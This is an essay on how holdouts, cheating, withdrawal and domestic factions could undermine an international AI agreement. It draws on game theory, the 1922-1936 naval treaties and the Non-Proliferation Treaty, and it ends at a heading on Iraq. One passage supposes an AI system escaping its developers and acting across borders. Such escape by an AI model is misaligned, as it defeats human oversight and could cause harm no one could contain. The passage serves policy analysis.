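# How splits among states, firms and factions could weaken an international AI agreement

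## Why agreements lose members: the actors and their incentives

In an international AI agreement, states promise one another to limit, slow or oversee the development of advanced AI systems. Proposals range from shared safety standards to inspections of data centres and a compute cap, which limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. No world government can enforce such promises. States choose whether to join a treaty, usually by ratifying it (approving it domestically after signing), and they can leave most treaties after giving notice. An agreement therefore lasts only while the actors who could wreck it prefer to stay in. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades when that happens, mostly in relation to pollution, tariffs and weapons.

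### The actors

The United States and China matter most, because their companies, with the American ones ahead, train nearly all of the most capable models, and because either government could make an agreement fail on its own. Other states have less direct influence, but several have something that both powers need. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits on them. States with capital and cheap electricity, such as those in the Persian Gulf, could offer data centres to a developer that wanted to escape limits at home.

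Most AI development happens inside companies, which a treaty does not normally bind, so each government has to bind them under its own law. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, with DeepSeek and Alibaba not far behind in China. These developers know more than any regulator about their next model, and they can lose customers if they slow down. Chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei supply the hardware. A compute cap would depend on knowing where their chips end up, but they profit from selling more of them. Publishers of downloadable models, which also include DeepSeek and Alibaba, release a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for anyone to copy, and a later agreement cannot recall the copies that thousands of people have already saved.

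### Four ways of failing

An agreement can fail at the outset because a state whose participation matters refuses to join. Such a state is a holdout, and it is also a free rider if it benefits from the other states' restraint. The economist Scott Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that some non-members are not free riders because they have no interest in the good a treaty provides, and argues that only free riders are a fair target for sanctions. Many states would have no interest in an AI treaty. For example, a poor country with no large data centres and more pressing worries may see no benefit in one.

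States that do join can cheat in secret. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after joining the 1972 convention that banned them. The convention had no inspectors, and defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements.

States can also leave openly, as the United States did in 2018 when it abandoned the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. International inspectors confirmed that Iran kept complying at first, but it reduced its compliance as renewed American sanctions tightened. The American exit had led to Iran's defection, the general term for acting against an agreement one has joined.

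The remaining danger is a faction, an organised group inside a state or an industry that has its own aims for the agreement. A faction can pull its state out or stop the state's leaders from delivering what they promised abroad. The Iran deal is also an example, since one American administration negotiated it and the next rejected it. The four failures overlap in practice but call for different remedies. Inspections, for example, can detect cheating but cannot overcome opposition in a legislature.

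### Two games

The standard explanation for why a state would break an agreement that leaves everyone better off is the prisoner's dilemma. In a two-state example, A and B can each restrain their AI development or race ahead. A state that restrains itself lowers its own payoff by 4 and raises both states' payoffs, including its own, by 3. These numbers come from an example in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998). In each cell, the first figure is A's payoff and the second is B's.

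| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose states A and B each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 0, although each would get 2 if both held back. More trust would not help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gets more by racing.

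Suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but racing ahead of a restrained rival is worth only 1 because a system built in a hurry also endangers its makers.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is an assurance game. Each state now prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and racing if the other races, so both mutual restraint and mutual racing are stable once established. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If a state that holds back alone loses 9 instead of 1, the required confidence rises to 90 per cent. Barrett and Dannenberg study a version with more players, the "tipping" game, in which nobody wants to contribute below a critical number of contributors and everybody does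 above it.

In an assurance game, verification (the means of checking that others comply) may be nearly enough to sustain an agreement, since a state that can see its rival holding back wants to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the parties also need penalties or payments large enough to make compliance the better choice.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This can't be true in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The conclusion requires either assurance payoffs, under which each side prefers restraint if the other also shows it, or a long series of rounds in which each side can respond to the other's moves. Repetition supports restraint less strongly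 for AI than for tariffs, because a government may believe that whoever builds the most advanced systems first gains a lasting advantage. That government would expect no later round in which it could be punished for a breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a forbidden capability.

So the dispute is about how much the winner of the race would gain and how likely a hastily built system is to harm the state that built it. Governments may disagree on either question, and an agreement between two of them fails if even one doubts the danger. If A's payoffs are those of the first table and B's those of the second, A races whatever B does, and B, seeing this, races as well.

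### A treaty among a hundred countries

With more than two players, a further difficulty appears even if nobody cheats, as Barrett's model of self-enforcing treaties shows. In the model, identical countries each decide whether to sign. The signatories then jointly choose what is best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Barrett assumes that everyone can observe what everyone does and that signatories always keep their word. A treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

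Take 100 countries, and let each country's restraint cost it 3.5 and give every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. Full restraint would leave each of them with 100 − 3.5 = 96.5. An outsider never restrains itself, since it would pay 3.5 to get back 1. The payoffs for agreements of different sizes are:

| Members restraining themselves | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
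| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 96.5 | (none outside) |

Four is the smallest group whose members gain from restraint, at 0.5 each. If one left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop. The leaver would then get 0 instead of 0.5, so it does better to stay. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies this theory to infectious disease, describes the mechanism as a carrot and a stick, because the coalition does more when a country joins and less when one leaves, though the punishment also hurts the coalition.

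A fifth country has no such reason to sign. It gets 4 by staying out and benefiting from the restraint of the four members, but would get only 1.5 by joining. If five countries had signed, any one of them could leave knowing that the remaining four would still find restraint worthwhile. The stable group therefore has four members. In general, when the benefit is the same for members and outsiders, the size of the stable group is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit, here 3.5 divided by 1. Those four countries produce a total gain of 386 for the world, which is 4 per cent of the possible 9,650.

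The 100 countries could try to prevent departures by signing a treaty under which everyone stops restraining themselves if anyone leaves. A country that believed the threat would stay, since leaving would reduce its payoff from 96.5 to 0. But if one did leave, the other 99 would still get 95.5 each by continuing to restrain themselves, and 0 by carrying out the threat. They would renegotiate and continue, and the leaver, which foresaw this, would get 99. This is why Barrett disagrees with earlier theory. The folk theorems show that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation in groups of any size, but the proofs allow threats that the punishers themselves would want to cancel. Once Barrett rules those out, the repeated version of the example also supports full cooperation among at most four countries.

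The stable group can be larger when the cost of restraint is higher, but universal treaties of this kind hold together when they achieve little. If the cost in the example rises from 3.5 to 99, all 100 countries join, because if even one left, the rest would gain nothing from restraint. Each country then gains only 1 from the agreement, so the world gains 100, compared with the 9,650 it would gain if all 100 joined at a cost of 3.5.

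The model treats countries as identical, but the ones that matter for AI plainly aren't, which may make cooperation easier. In Barrett's model two countries can always sustain full cooperation, and trouble can start with the third, so a bargain between the United States and China alone would face less of this problem than a global one, at least until other states caught up. The results are also less general than they look, because the consensus on small coalitions rests on particular numerical forms for costs and benefits, as Karp and Simon (2012) note in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*. Treaty-makers can also change the payoffs by penalizing outsiders, which enlarges the stable group, as the parties to the ozone treaty found.

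An entry-into-force threshold is the number of ratifications a treaty needs before it binds anyone. It puts each of the first few ratifiers in a position a little like that of the critical fourth member, because each knows the treaty won't take effect unless it joins. But Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their threshold requires, which suggests that in practice the threshold mainly helps states act together and does little to deter free riding.

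In the model, the worst that a cheating member can do is behave like a country that has left, so a penalty strong enough to keep members from leaving also deters cheating. This assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. A state training a model in a hidden data centre keeps the benefits of membership while it cheats, so its gain from cheating depends on the chance of detection.

### Total effort and the weakest participant

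In the hundred-country example, restraint adds up no matter which countries supply it. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* distinguishes public goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states from those that depend on the states that contribute least. A review of the book uses climate change and polio to illustrate the difference. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter, so other countries can limit warming without them, but eradicating polio requires every country to do its part.

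The payoffs are different for a good like polio eradication. If there are again 100 countries and restraint still costs each one 3.5, but the benefit to each is 100 when all of them show restraint and nothing when even one does not, full restraint still leaves each country with 96.5. A country that defects now gets 0, because it destroys the benefit for itself as well. Since no country can free-ride, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game with 100 players.

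Such an agreement is stable but very brittle. Suppose each country thinks that each of the other 99 will independently hold back with a probability of 99 per cent. The chance that they all do is then about 37 per cent, and restraint is still worthwhile. At 95 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent, and restraint is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is near 97 per cent. These calculations also assume that every government wants what the agreement provides, and a single government that would rather be first, whatever the risk, ends the agreement for the other 99.

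One uncontrolled AI project could defeat an agreement if it could do harm that everyone else together could neither prevent nor contain. A system that escaped its developers and acted across borders would be such a case, and a system that gave its owner a decisive military lead might be another. Limiting harms that grow with the number of systems in use, such as fraud, depends instead on everyone's combined effort, so an agreement covering most of the world's AI computing would bring most of the benefit of one covering all of it.

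Even in the dangerous case, the weakest participant is the least restrained actor among those able to build the dangerous system, not the least willing of nearly 200 states. A country without a large stock of advanced chips cannot train a frontier model, whether or not it signs the agreement. Few actors can build such a system at present, but the number rises as chips spread and training gets cheaper, and it rises immediately when someone releases the weights of a capable model. Partial restraint also gives members time. If the leaders hold back and the next-best project needs two more years to reach the same point, members gain two years to prepare defences, which is useful even if an outsider eventually builds the system.

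### Bargaining abroad and at home

Governments are divided internally, although the discussion so far has treated each state as a single player with one set of payoffs. *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, by the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), accounts for these divisions by modelling a leader who negotiates at two tables at once. The leader bargains with foreign counterparts at the first table (Level I) and with legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers, whose approval the leader needs, at the second (Level II). A leader's win-set is the set of agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

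A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of deals that would be ratified at home, can help a government in bargaining. During the Panama Canal talks, American negotiators warned Panama that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and that further concessions could lead the Senate to reject it. The same constraint makes an agreement fragile. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, where a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, where a leader intends to keep a commitment but cannot. For instance, the US Congress refused to abolish a customs rule that American negotiators had agreed to give up in the Kennedy Round of trade talks. Other governments may struggle to tell the two kinds of defection apart, partly because a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature.

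Putnam's "ratification" covers any domestic decision, formal or informal, needed to endorse or carry out a deal, and it is not limited to democracies. The Japanese military, for example, had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Ratification in this sense also fails if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity plan their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. Frontier developers would be in a similar position under an AI treaty. They would have no vote on it, but a government that relies on them for technical knowledge and military systems would find it hard to carry out a treaty they resisted.

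Factions can also make an agreement possible. Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus of 1 per cent of national product, Japan promised to pursue 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to free its oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out almost all of these promises. In each country, a strong minority inside the government already wanted the policy but had been losing the argument at home until foreign pressure helped it win. One Japanese finance official put the causes at "Seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics." On this account, an AI agreement is more likely to succeed where officials or companies in each country already favour restraint for reasons of their own, but it is vulnerable if those people lose office.

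### What a good compliance record proves

States mostly keep the treaties they sign, but they also choose which treaties to sign, and may avoid those they would be tempted to break. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) therefore argues that the compliance record proves much less than it seems to. The paper was responding to the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had concluded from this record that punishment hardly matters. In their view, violations come mainly from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and the remedy is consultation and help. The paper compares relying on the compliance record to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make as few mistakes as before because it has switched to easier music.

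A treaty's difficulty can be measured by its depth, the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one model of two countries cutting tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The SALT II agreement of 1979 between the United States and the Soviet Union was shallow by this measure. It limited launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent.

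The missile treaties at the end of the Cold War are a problem for this argument because they made real cuts without any provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues grant this, but reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the two sides may have made similar cuts anyway. That may be right, but a defender of the theory could say the same of almost any deep treaty that survived without penalties, which makes the claim hard to refute.

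Barrett objects that both camps argue about whether members comply but overlook whether states join. In the hundred-country example, no member cheats, yet 96 countries stay outside. Countries can free ride even under a treaty with full membership, if the parties have set the obligations low enough for everyone to sign. Barrett thinks such a "broad but shallow" treaty can still be the better choice where each additional member lowers the total cost.

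*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) tested whether deeper treaties attract fewer members, using ratifications of more than 200 global environmental treaties and examining each component of depth separately. Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer members. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on membership, while financial or technical assistance raised it substantially and dispute settlement procedures also raised it. The paper presents this as moderately good news, since negotiators need not remove inspections to attract members.

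The result is less encouraging for AI, because a compute cap is a highly specific obligation and specificity was the feature that deterred states from joining. The data also cover only treaties that governments managed to conclude, and Bernauer and colleagues accept that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty. They also cite a 2004 model by Michael Gilligan in which depth reduces membership only if every party has to adopt the same policy. An AI treaty could therefore impose strict duties on the few states that host frontier developers and much lighter ones on the rest.

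## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and the split in the Japanese navy

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 bound only the five states with large navies. It set unequal limits on their capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that most admirals expected to decide a war at sea. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The resulting 5:5:3 ratio among the three largest navies limited Japan to 60 per cent of the American tonnage. Many Japanese officers never accepted this figure, and they eventually got their country out of the treaty.

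### The bargain at Washington

*The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), a collection of essays, describes how Britain, Japan and the United States were drifting into a race to build warships after the First World War. Congress had voted in 1916 for a fleet as strong as any in the world. Japan planned eight battleships and eight battle cruisers in reply, and Britain, deep in debt to American lenders, was preparing to build again to avoid falling to third place. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference by proposing that all three stop building and scrap many of the ships they had.

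The final text, reproduced in the World and Japan Database as *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), also limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. Members could not build oversized warships for outsiders or pass their old warships on to foreign navies. They had to tell one another when they began a new capital ship and how large it was, but the treaty did not provide for inspectors. Cruisers, destroyers and submarines could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but members could build as many as they liked.

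In return for Japan's lower naval limit, the United States promised not to fortify the Philippines or Guam any further, and Britain promised the same for Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, neither country could easily fight in Japanese waters.

### Sixty per cent or seventy

Japanese planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be at least 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet. If Japan had 70 per cent of the American tonnage, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, which was slightly too small to attack. If Japan had 60 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.67 times as large, which was enough. According to Japanese intelligence, American planners also thought they needed a fleet 1.5 times as large. Officers in both countries had learned strategy from the American theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan. By their shared reasoning, an American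 attack was feasible only if Japan had no more than two-thirds of the American tonnage, so no ratio could satisfy both navies.

Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, believed that industrial strength would decide a modern war and that a naval race with the United States would ruin Japan financially. He therefore accepted a ratio of 60 per cent in exchange for the freeze on bases. His chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, thought American wealth was a reason to insist on a higher ratio. He argued that the United States could build quickly once a war began and so needed few ships in peacetime, while Japan needed many. He also held that a sovereign state was entitled to equality, so he regarded 70 per cent as already a concession. On the day Japan accepted the lower figure, he was seen in tears, shouting that war with America had begun.

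The historian Sadao Asada, who reconstructs this quarrel from Japanese naval records in the same collection, thinks the minister, Kato Tomosaburo, won too easily, overruling his subordinates without persuading them. Kato hoped to let civilians serve as navy minister and to put the Naval General Staff, which planned for war, firmly under the minister's control. He died in August 1923 with neither reform in place. Earlier that year, the army and navy staffs had secured a new national defence policy that named the United States as the main enemy and described a clash as inevitable.

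Kato Tomosaburo's followers, later known as the Treaty Faction, worked mostly in the Navy Ministry, where they dealt with budgets and politicians. Kato Kanji's followers, the Fleet Faction, were strongest in the General Staff and among officers at sea. The 1922 treaty also damaged careers. The naval academy's entering class that year was less than a fifth the size of the previous year's.

### Cruisers, submarines and false weights

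Navies shifted much of the effort they had saved on battleships to the types of ship whose numbers the treaty had not limited. The 10,000-ton ceiling for a cruiser became a design target, and Japanese planners began to regard cruisers of that size as "semi-capital ships". Kato Kanji's ally Suetsugu Nobumasa devised a plan for large, fast submarines to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, which would improve Japan's odds when the battleships met. France also built cruisers and submarines to make up for its small allowance of battleships. A compute cap on AI could similarly lead developers to put more effort into improving their algorithms.

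The navy also used training to make up for its missing ships. Kato Kanji, as commander of the Combined Fleet, ordered relentless night exercises. In August 1927 four cruisers collided during one of them, causing 120 casualties.

An attempt to limit the smaller ships had failed that summer at Geneva, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. Japan's delegates had provisionally accepted a ratio of 65 per cent for cruisers and destroyers, but the vice-minister in Tokyo, Osumi Mineo, ordered them to withdraw the offer. Osumi was close to Kato Kanji.

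The best-known cheating was over the weight of ships. Japan declared its Nachi and Atago cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they reportedly displaced some 3,000 tons more, according to Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*. British officials complained that the Americans were breaking the rules on modernising old battleships. Foreign observers cannot easily check a warship's weight, even though the ship itself is hard to hide. The extra tonnage made the cruisers stronger but did not change the balance in battleships. Japan's preparations for the end of the limits mattered more, and they were apparently legal. Hall found that Japan's building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the treaties would expire.

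### London, 1930: who commands the navy?

The five powers met again in London in January 1930 to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, wanted an agreement because he was trying to cut spending and stay on good terms with the West. His government's demands and the terms it accepted were as follows:

| | Japan's demand | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
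| All smaller warships together | 70% of the American total | just under 70% |
| Heavy cruisers | 70% | 60%, but slightly above 70% in practice until 1936 |
| Submarines | 78,000 tons | 52,700 tons, equal to the United States |

The heavy-cruiser figure has two parts because the Americans promised not to complete three of their ships while the treaty lasted. Japan's civilian chief delegate, Wakatsuki Reijiro, thought he had essentially won all three demands. Naval officers disagreed because the cut in submarines undermined their plan to wear down the American fleet. Even the delegation's chief naval adviser, who supported arms limits, opposed the deal. Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, urged the navy minister to resign in protest, although historians often count him in the Treaty Faction.

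Hamaguchi accepted the terms anyway. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Kato Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, tried to appeal to the emperor to block the treaty. Under the constitution the emperor held supreme command of the armed forces, and the chiefs of staff could advise him without going through the cabinet. The treaty's opponents argued that the government had usurped the emperor's command by fixing the size of the fleet against the naval chief's advice. If they were right, no cabinet could sign an arms treaty unless the General Staff agreed. Hori Teikichi, a leading member of the Treaty Faction, replied that the size of the fleet was a budget question and therefore for the government to decide.

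The main opposition party, the Seiyukai, used the General Staff's argument to attack Hamaguchi. On 20 May a naval staff officer killed himself in protest at the treaty, according to *The Naval Pact*, a news report in the newspaper archive Papers Past. Hamaguchi had the support of public opinion and of Saionji, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the throne, and Japan ratified the treaty in October 1930. But in July the Supreme Military Council had told the emperor that the navy opposed continuing the treaty after 1936. In Putnam's terms, Hamaguchi had won domestic ratification for only a few years.

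France and Italy stayed outside the new limits because France would not accept equality with Italy. The treaty's "escalator clause" let a member exceed its limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened it. France's submarine force grew larger than Britain's, but Britain never used the clause because it feared upsetting the balance with the United States and Japan. The clause let members respond to outsiders without leaving the treaty, but using it could have restarted the naval arms race.

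### From the shooting of Hamaguchi to the end of the treaties

An ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi in November 1930, and he died of the wound the following year. In September 1931, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, began to seize the region without the cabinet's approval. Inukai Tsuyoshi became prime minister that December, and on 15 May 1932 a group of young naval officers and army cadets killed him. Three of the naval officers involved came from academy classes affected by the cuts that followed the Washington treaty.

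Inukai led the Seiyukai in 1930, and the National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* places him among the London treaty's opponents, so he should not be counted as a martyr for the treaties. His killers wanted to end government by political parties, which his own party had weakened by arguing that a cabinet could not overrule the naval staff.

Osumi, navy minister from 1933, then forced out or retired early the leading supporters of arms limits, including Hori. The navy also began trying to win over the public in mid-1933, according to *Return to great power competition*, a study of its publicity campaigns. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. The treaty required two years' notice and could not expire before 31 December 1936, so Japan left at the first opportunity. A single member's notice ended the treaty for everyone. Japan walked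 out of another conference in London in January 1936, and the limits on its fleet lapsed at the end of the year.

Okada Keisuke, an admiral who had helped get the London treaty through in 1930, was prime minister when Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. By then, having a treaty supporter as prime minister was no longer enough to keep Japan in.

### Faction or China?

Asada traces the collapse to the revolt inside the navy. He quotes Saito Makoto, the admiral who succeeded Inukai as prime minister, as saying in 1933 that the trouble stemmed from Kato Kanji's hostility to Kato Tomosaburo's policy. The timing supports this view, since fourteen months before the army moved in Manchuria, the navy told the emperor that it would not accept an extension of the London treaty. As late as 1928, a committee of senior officers had found the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous" because it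 held back rivals with far more industry. That was still true in 1934, but by then Osumi had removed many of the officers who believed it.

Other historians put more weight on events outside the navy. Goldstein and Maurer, in their introduction, stress that Japan's security depended on its claims on the Asian mainland as well as on the naval balance, and that the seizure of Manchuria showed how weak the Washington agreements were. Ernest May, in the foreword, blames the Depression, because the international order of the 1920s had relied on the American economy. If Japan was determined to expand in China against American opposition, it had reason to reject a smaller fleet, whichever faction ran the navy.

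The 1928 report also supports this side. The committee favoured the treaty partly because it believed that Americans were coming to accept Japan's policy in China and that no remaining dispute could cause a war. Nobody could count on either belief after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. Kato Kanji also linked naval limits to China. In March 1930 he ended a list of objections to the American terms by proposing a political treaty on the Pacific that would cover relations with the United States over China, according to a Japanese newspaper report relayed in *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*.

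Hall blames the ratio itself, which he calls a "disastrous mistake". It humiliated the Japanese leaders who accepted it, while the freeze on bases left Japan dominant off the Chinese coast anyway. The ratio therefore hurt the West politically without giving it a military advantage. But a more generous ratio might not have satisfied the Fleet Faction for long, since by the late 1920s Kato Kanji had decided that even 70 per cent was too little.

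Neither the split in the navy nor the conflict in China seems enough on its own to explain why the treaties collapsed. The navy's revolt began in 1922, well before the invasion of Manchuria in 1931, which was the army's doing. Both, however, depended on the government's inability to control its armed forces. The army went to war without the cabinet's permission and the navy claimed a veto over treaties, so the cabinet could not reliably keep a promise to foreign governments, even if it wanted to.

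### What the treaties achieved

The Washington conference condemned about seventy capital ships and stopped the race to build new ones. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz has argued that this would have happened without a treaty, because voters would not have paid for the ships. Maurer disagrees, pointing out that British attempts to reach a deal with the Americans failed twice in 1919, and that President Harding privately intended to go on building if the conference failed. Maurer's argument is stronger for the early 1920s, though nobody can know how long Congress would have kept paying. Hall adds that Britain, under the name of parity, gave up its naval supremacy to the United States with very little friction, which nobody had planned.

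The treaties disadvantaged the states that kept to them. Goldstein and Maurer argue that the treaties slowed British and American rearmament in the 1930s. The limits caused only part of this delay, because in 1930 Japan was the only power that had built close to its allowance in every class of smaller warship.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the Washington treaty a relative success. He would omit a right of early withdrawal from an AI agreement if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. The naval treaty had no such right in peacetime, and Japan formally stayed in until the first date it was allowed to leave. But Finke warns that AI developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to race, much as Japan did with the ships it planned to finish in 1937.

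## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: holdouts, cheats and one withdrawal

The naval treaties allowed Japan a smaller fleet than its main rivals. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is far more unequal. It lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids all the others to have them. Even so, almost every state has joined. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

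### The bargain

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states may not hand over nuclear weapons or help other states to make them |
| II | All other parties give up making or acquiring them |
| III | Those parties accept inspections of all their nuclear material, and exporters may supply them only under inspection |
| IV | Every party may use nuclear energy peacefully, and those with the technology should share it |
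| VI | Every party must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament |
| X | A party may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests |

Under Article IX, only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. They are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. France and China were holdouts for more than twenty years, until they joined the treaty in 1992.

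The non-nuclear states' promise in Article II binds them from the day they join, and inspectors check it, whereas the disarmament promise in Article VI has no deadline and no inspectors. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and the non-nuclear states' best means of pressing for disarmament was the threat not to renew it. They lost that threat in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

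The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections and helps countries use nuclear energy. Each non-nuclear party declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal it and monitor it with cameras. They aim to detect in time if a state diverts a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that means 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

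A Board of Governors from 35 states oversees the agency. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's member states elect the other 22. The agency cannot punish a state. The board can only report it to the UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

### Why reluctant states joined

Many countries had no wish for a bomb, so they gave up little by joining, and the treaty also bound their neighbours. The hard cases were industrial states with an enemy nearby. The United States won over several of them with alliance guarantees, promises to defend them with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. West Germany ratified only in 1975 and Japan in 1976. American negotiators also made sure that the text allowed for American nuclear weapons on allied soil under American control. *2026 NPT Review Conference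 Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that some parties still object to this arrangement and that several western European governments had to defend it again that year.

In South Korea, security guarantees, pressure and supply controls worked together. The country signed the treaty in 1968 but delayed ratifying it. In 1969 President Nixon said that Asian allies should do more to defend themselves, and in 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

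In May 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and exporters began to scrutinize their customers more closely. Canada was selling South Korea a power reactor and the United States was financing another, and both pressed South Korea to ratify the treaty. It did so in April 1975 but kept its order for the French plant. American officials warned that going ahead would put the whole relationship at risk, including the alliance, and Park's government cancelled the order in early 1976. Some weapons research apparently continued while President Carter planned to withdraw the remaining American ground troops, a plan he suspended in 1979.

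Ratifying the treaty did not by itself stop South Korea from trying to buy the plant. The alliance did more, because it reduced South Korea's need for a bomb and let the United States threaten to withdraw its protection. Taiwan, which also depended on American protection, shut down its own programme under American pressure in 1988. Such guarantees have to be maintained, however. In 2023, when many South Koreans again favoured a national bomb, the United States promised the country closer consultation on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT.

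Ukraine got a much weaker promise. It gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and joined the treaty in 1994, in return for assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. The assurances did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

### The holdouts and India's exemption

India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, so they did not break it by building nuclear weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and the treaty recognised China's bomb but would have denied India one. Pakistan, which lost a war to India in 1971, would not join unless India did, and it tested its first bombs in May 1998, within weeks of a series of Indian tests. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though Finke notes that it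 is commonly believed to have had them before the treaty existed. Help with civilian reactors did not persuade any of the three to join, and no ally offered India or Pakistan a guarantee like South Korea's.

The main nuclear exporters responded to India's 1974 test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export rules. From 1992 the group required any buyer that the treaty did not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA inspections at all its nuclear facilities. India was short of uranium but would not open its weapons programme to inspectors, so it could buy almost nothing.

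The United States decided in 2005 to end this isolation, partly because it wanted India as a counterweight to China. On 6 September 2008 the suppliers' group, which decides by consensus and then had 45 members, exempted India from the rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to drop their objections. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, to tighten its export controls and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It kept its bombs and kept the other eight reactors closed to inspectors.

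Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal. Its defenders argued that India was never going to disarm, that it had not passed its technology to others, and that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting a handful. Critics replied that other countries had given up nuclear weapons in return for this kind of trade, while India got the trade and kept its weapons. Imported fuel would also let India save its own scarce uranium for weapons. Pakistan asked for the same terms and did not get them. From 2009 it blocked talks on a treaty to stop the production of bomb material, and China sold it more reactors, arguing that an older contract covered them.

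The critics were right that the deal rewarded a holdout. But India could not have joined the treaty without disarming, because the 1967 cut-off permanently barred it from joining as a nuclear state. The alternative to making an exception was to isolate India indefinitely, and the exception did at least bring some restraint. No member has left the treaty to seek the same terms. The deal may still have done harm by showing that a large enough country can hold out until others need it.

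### Iraq's secret programme

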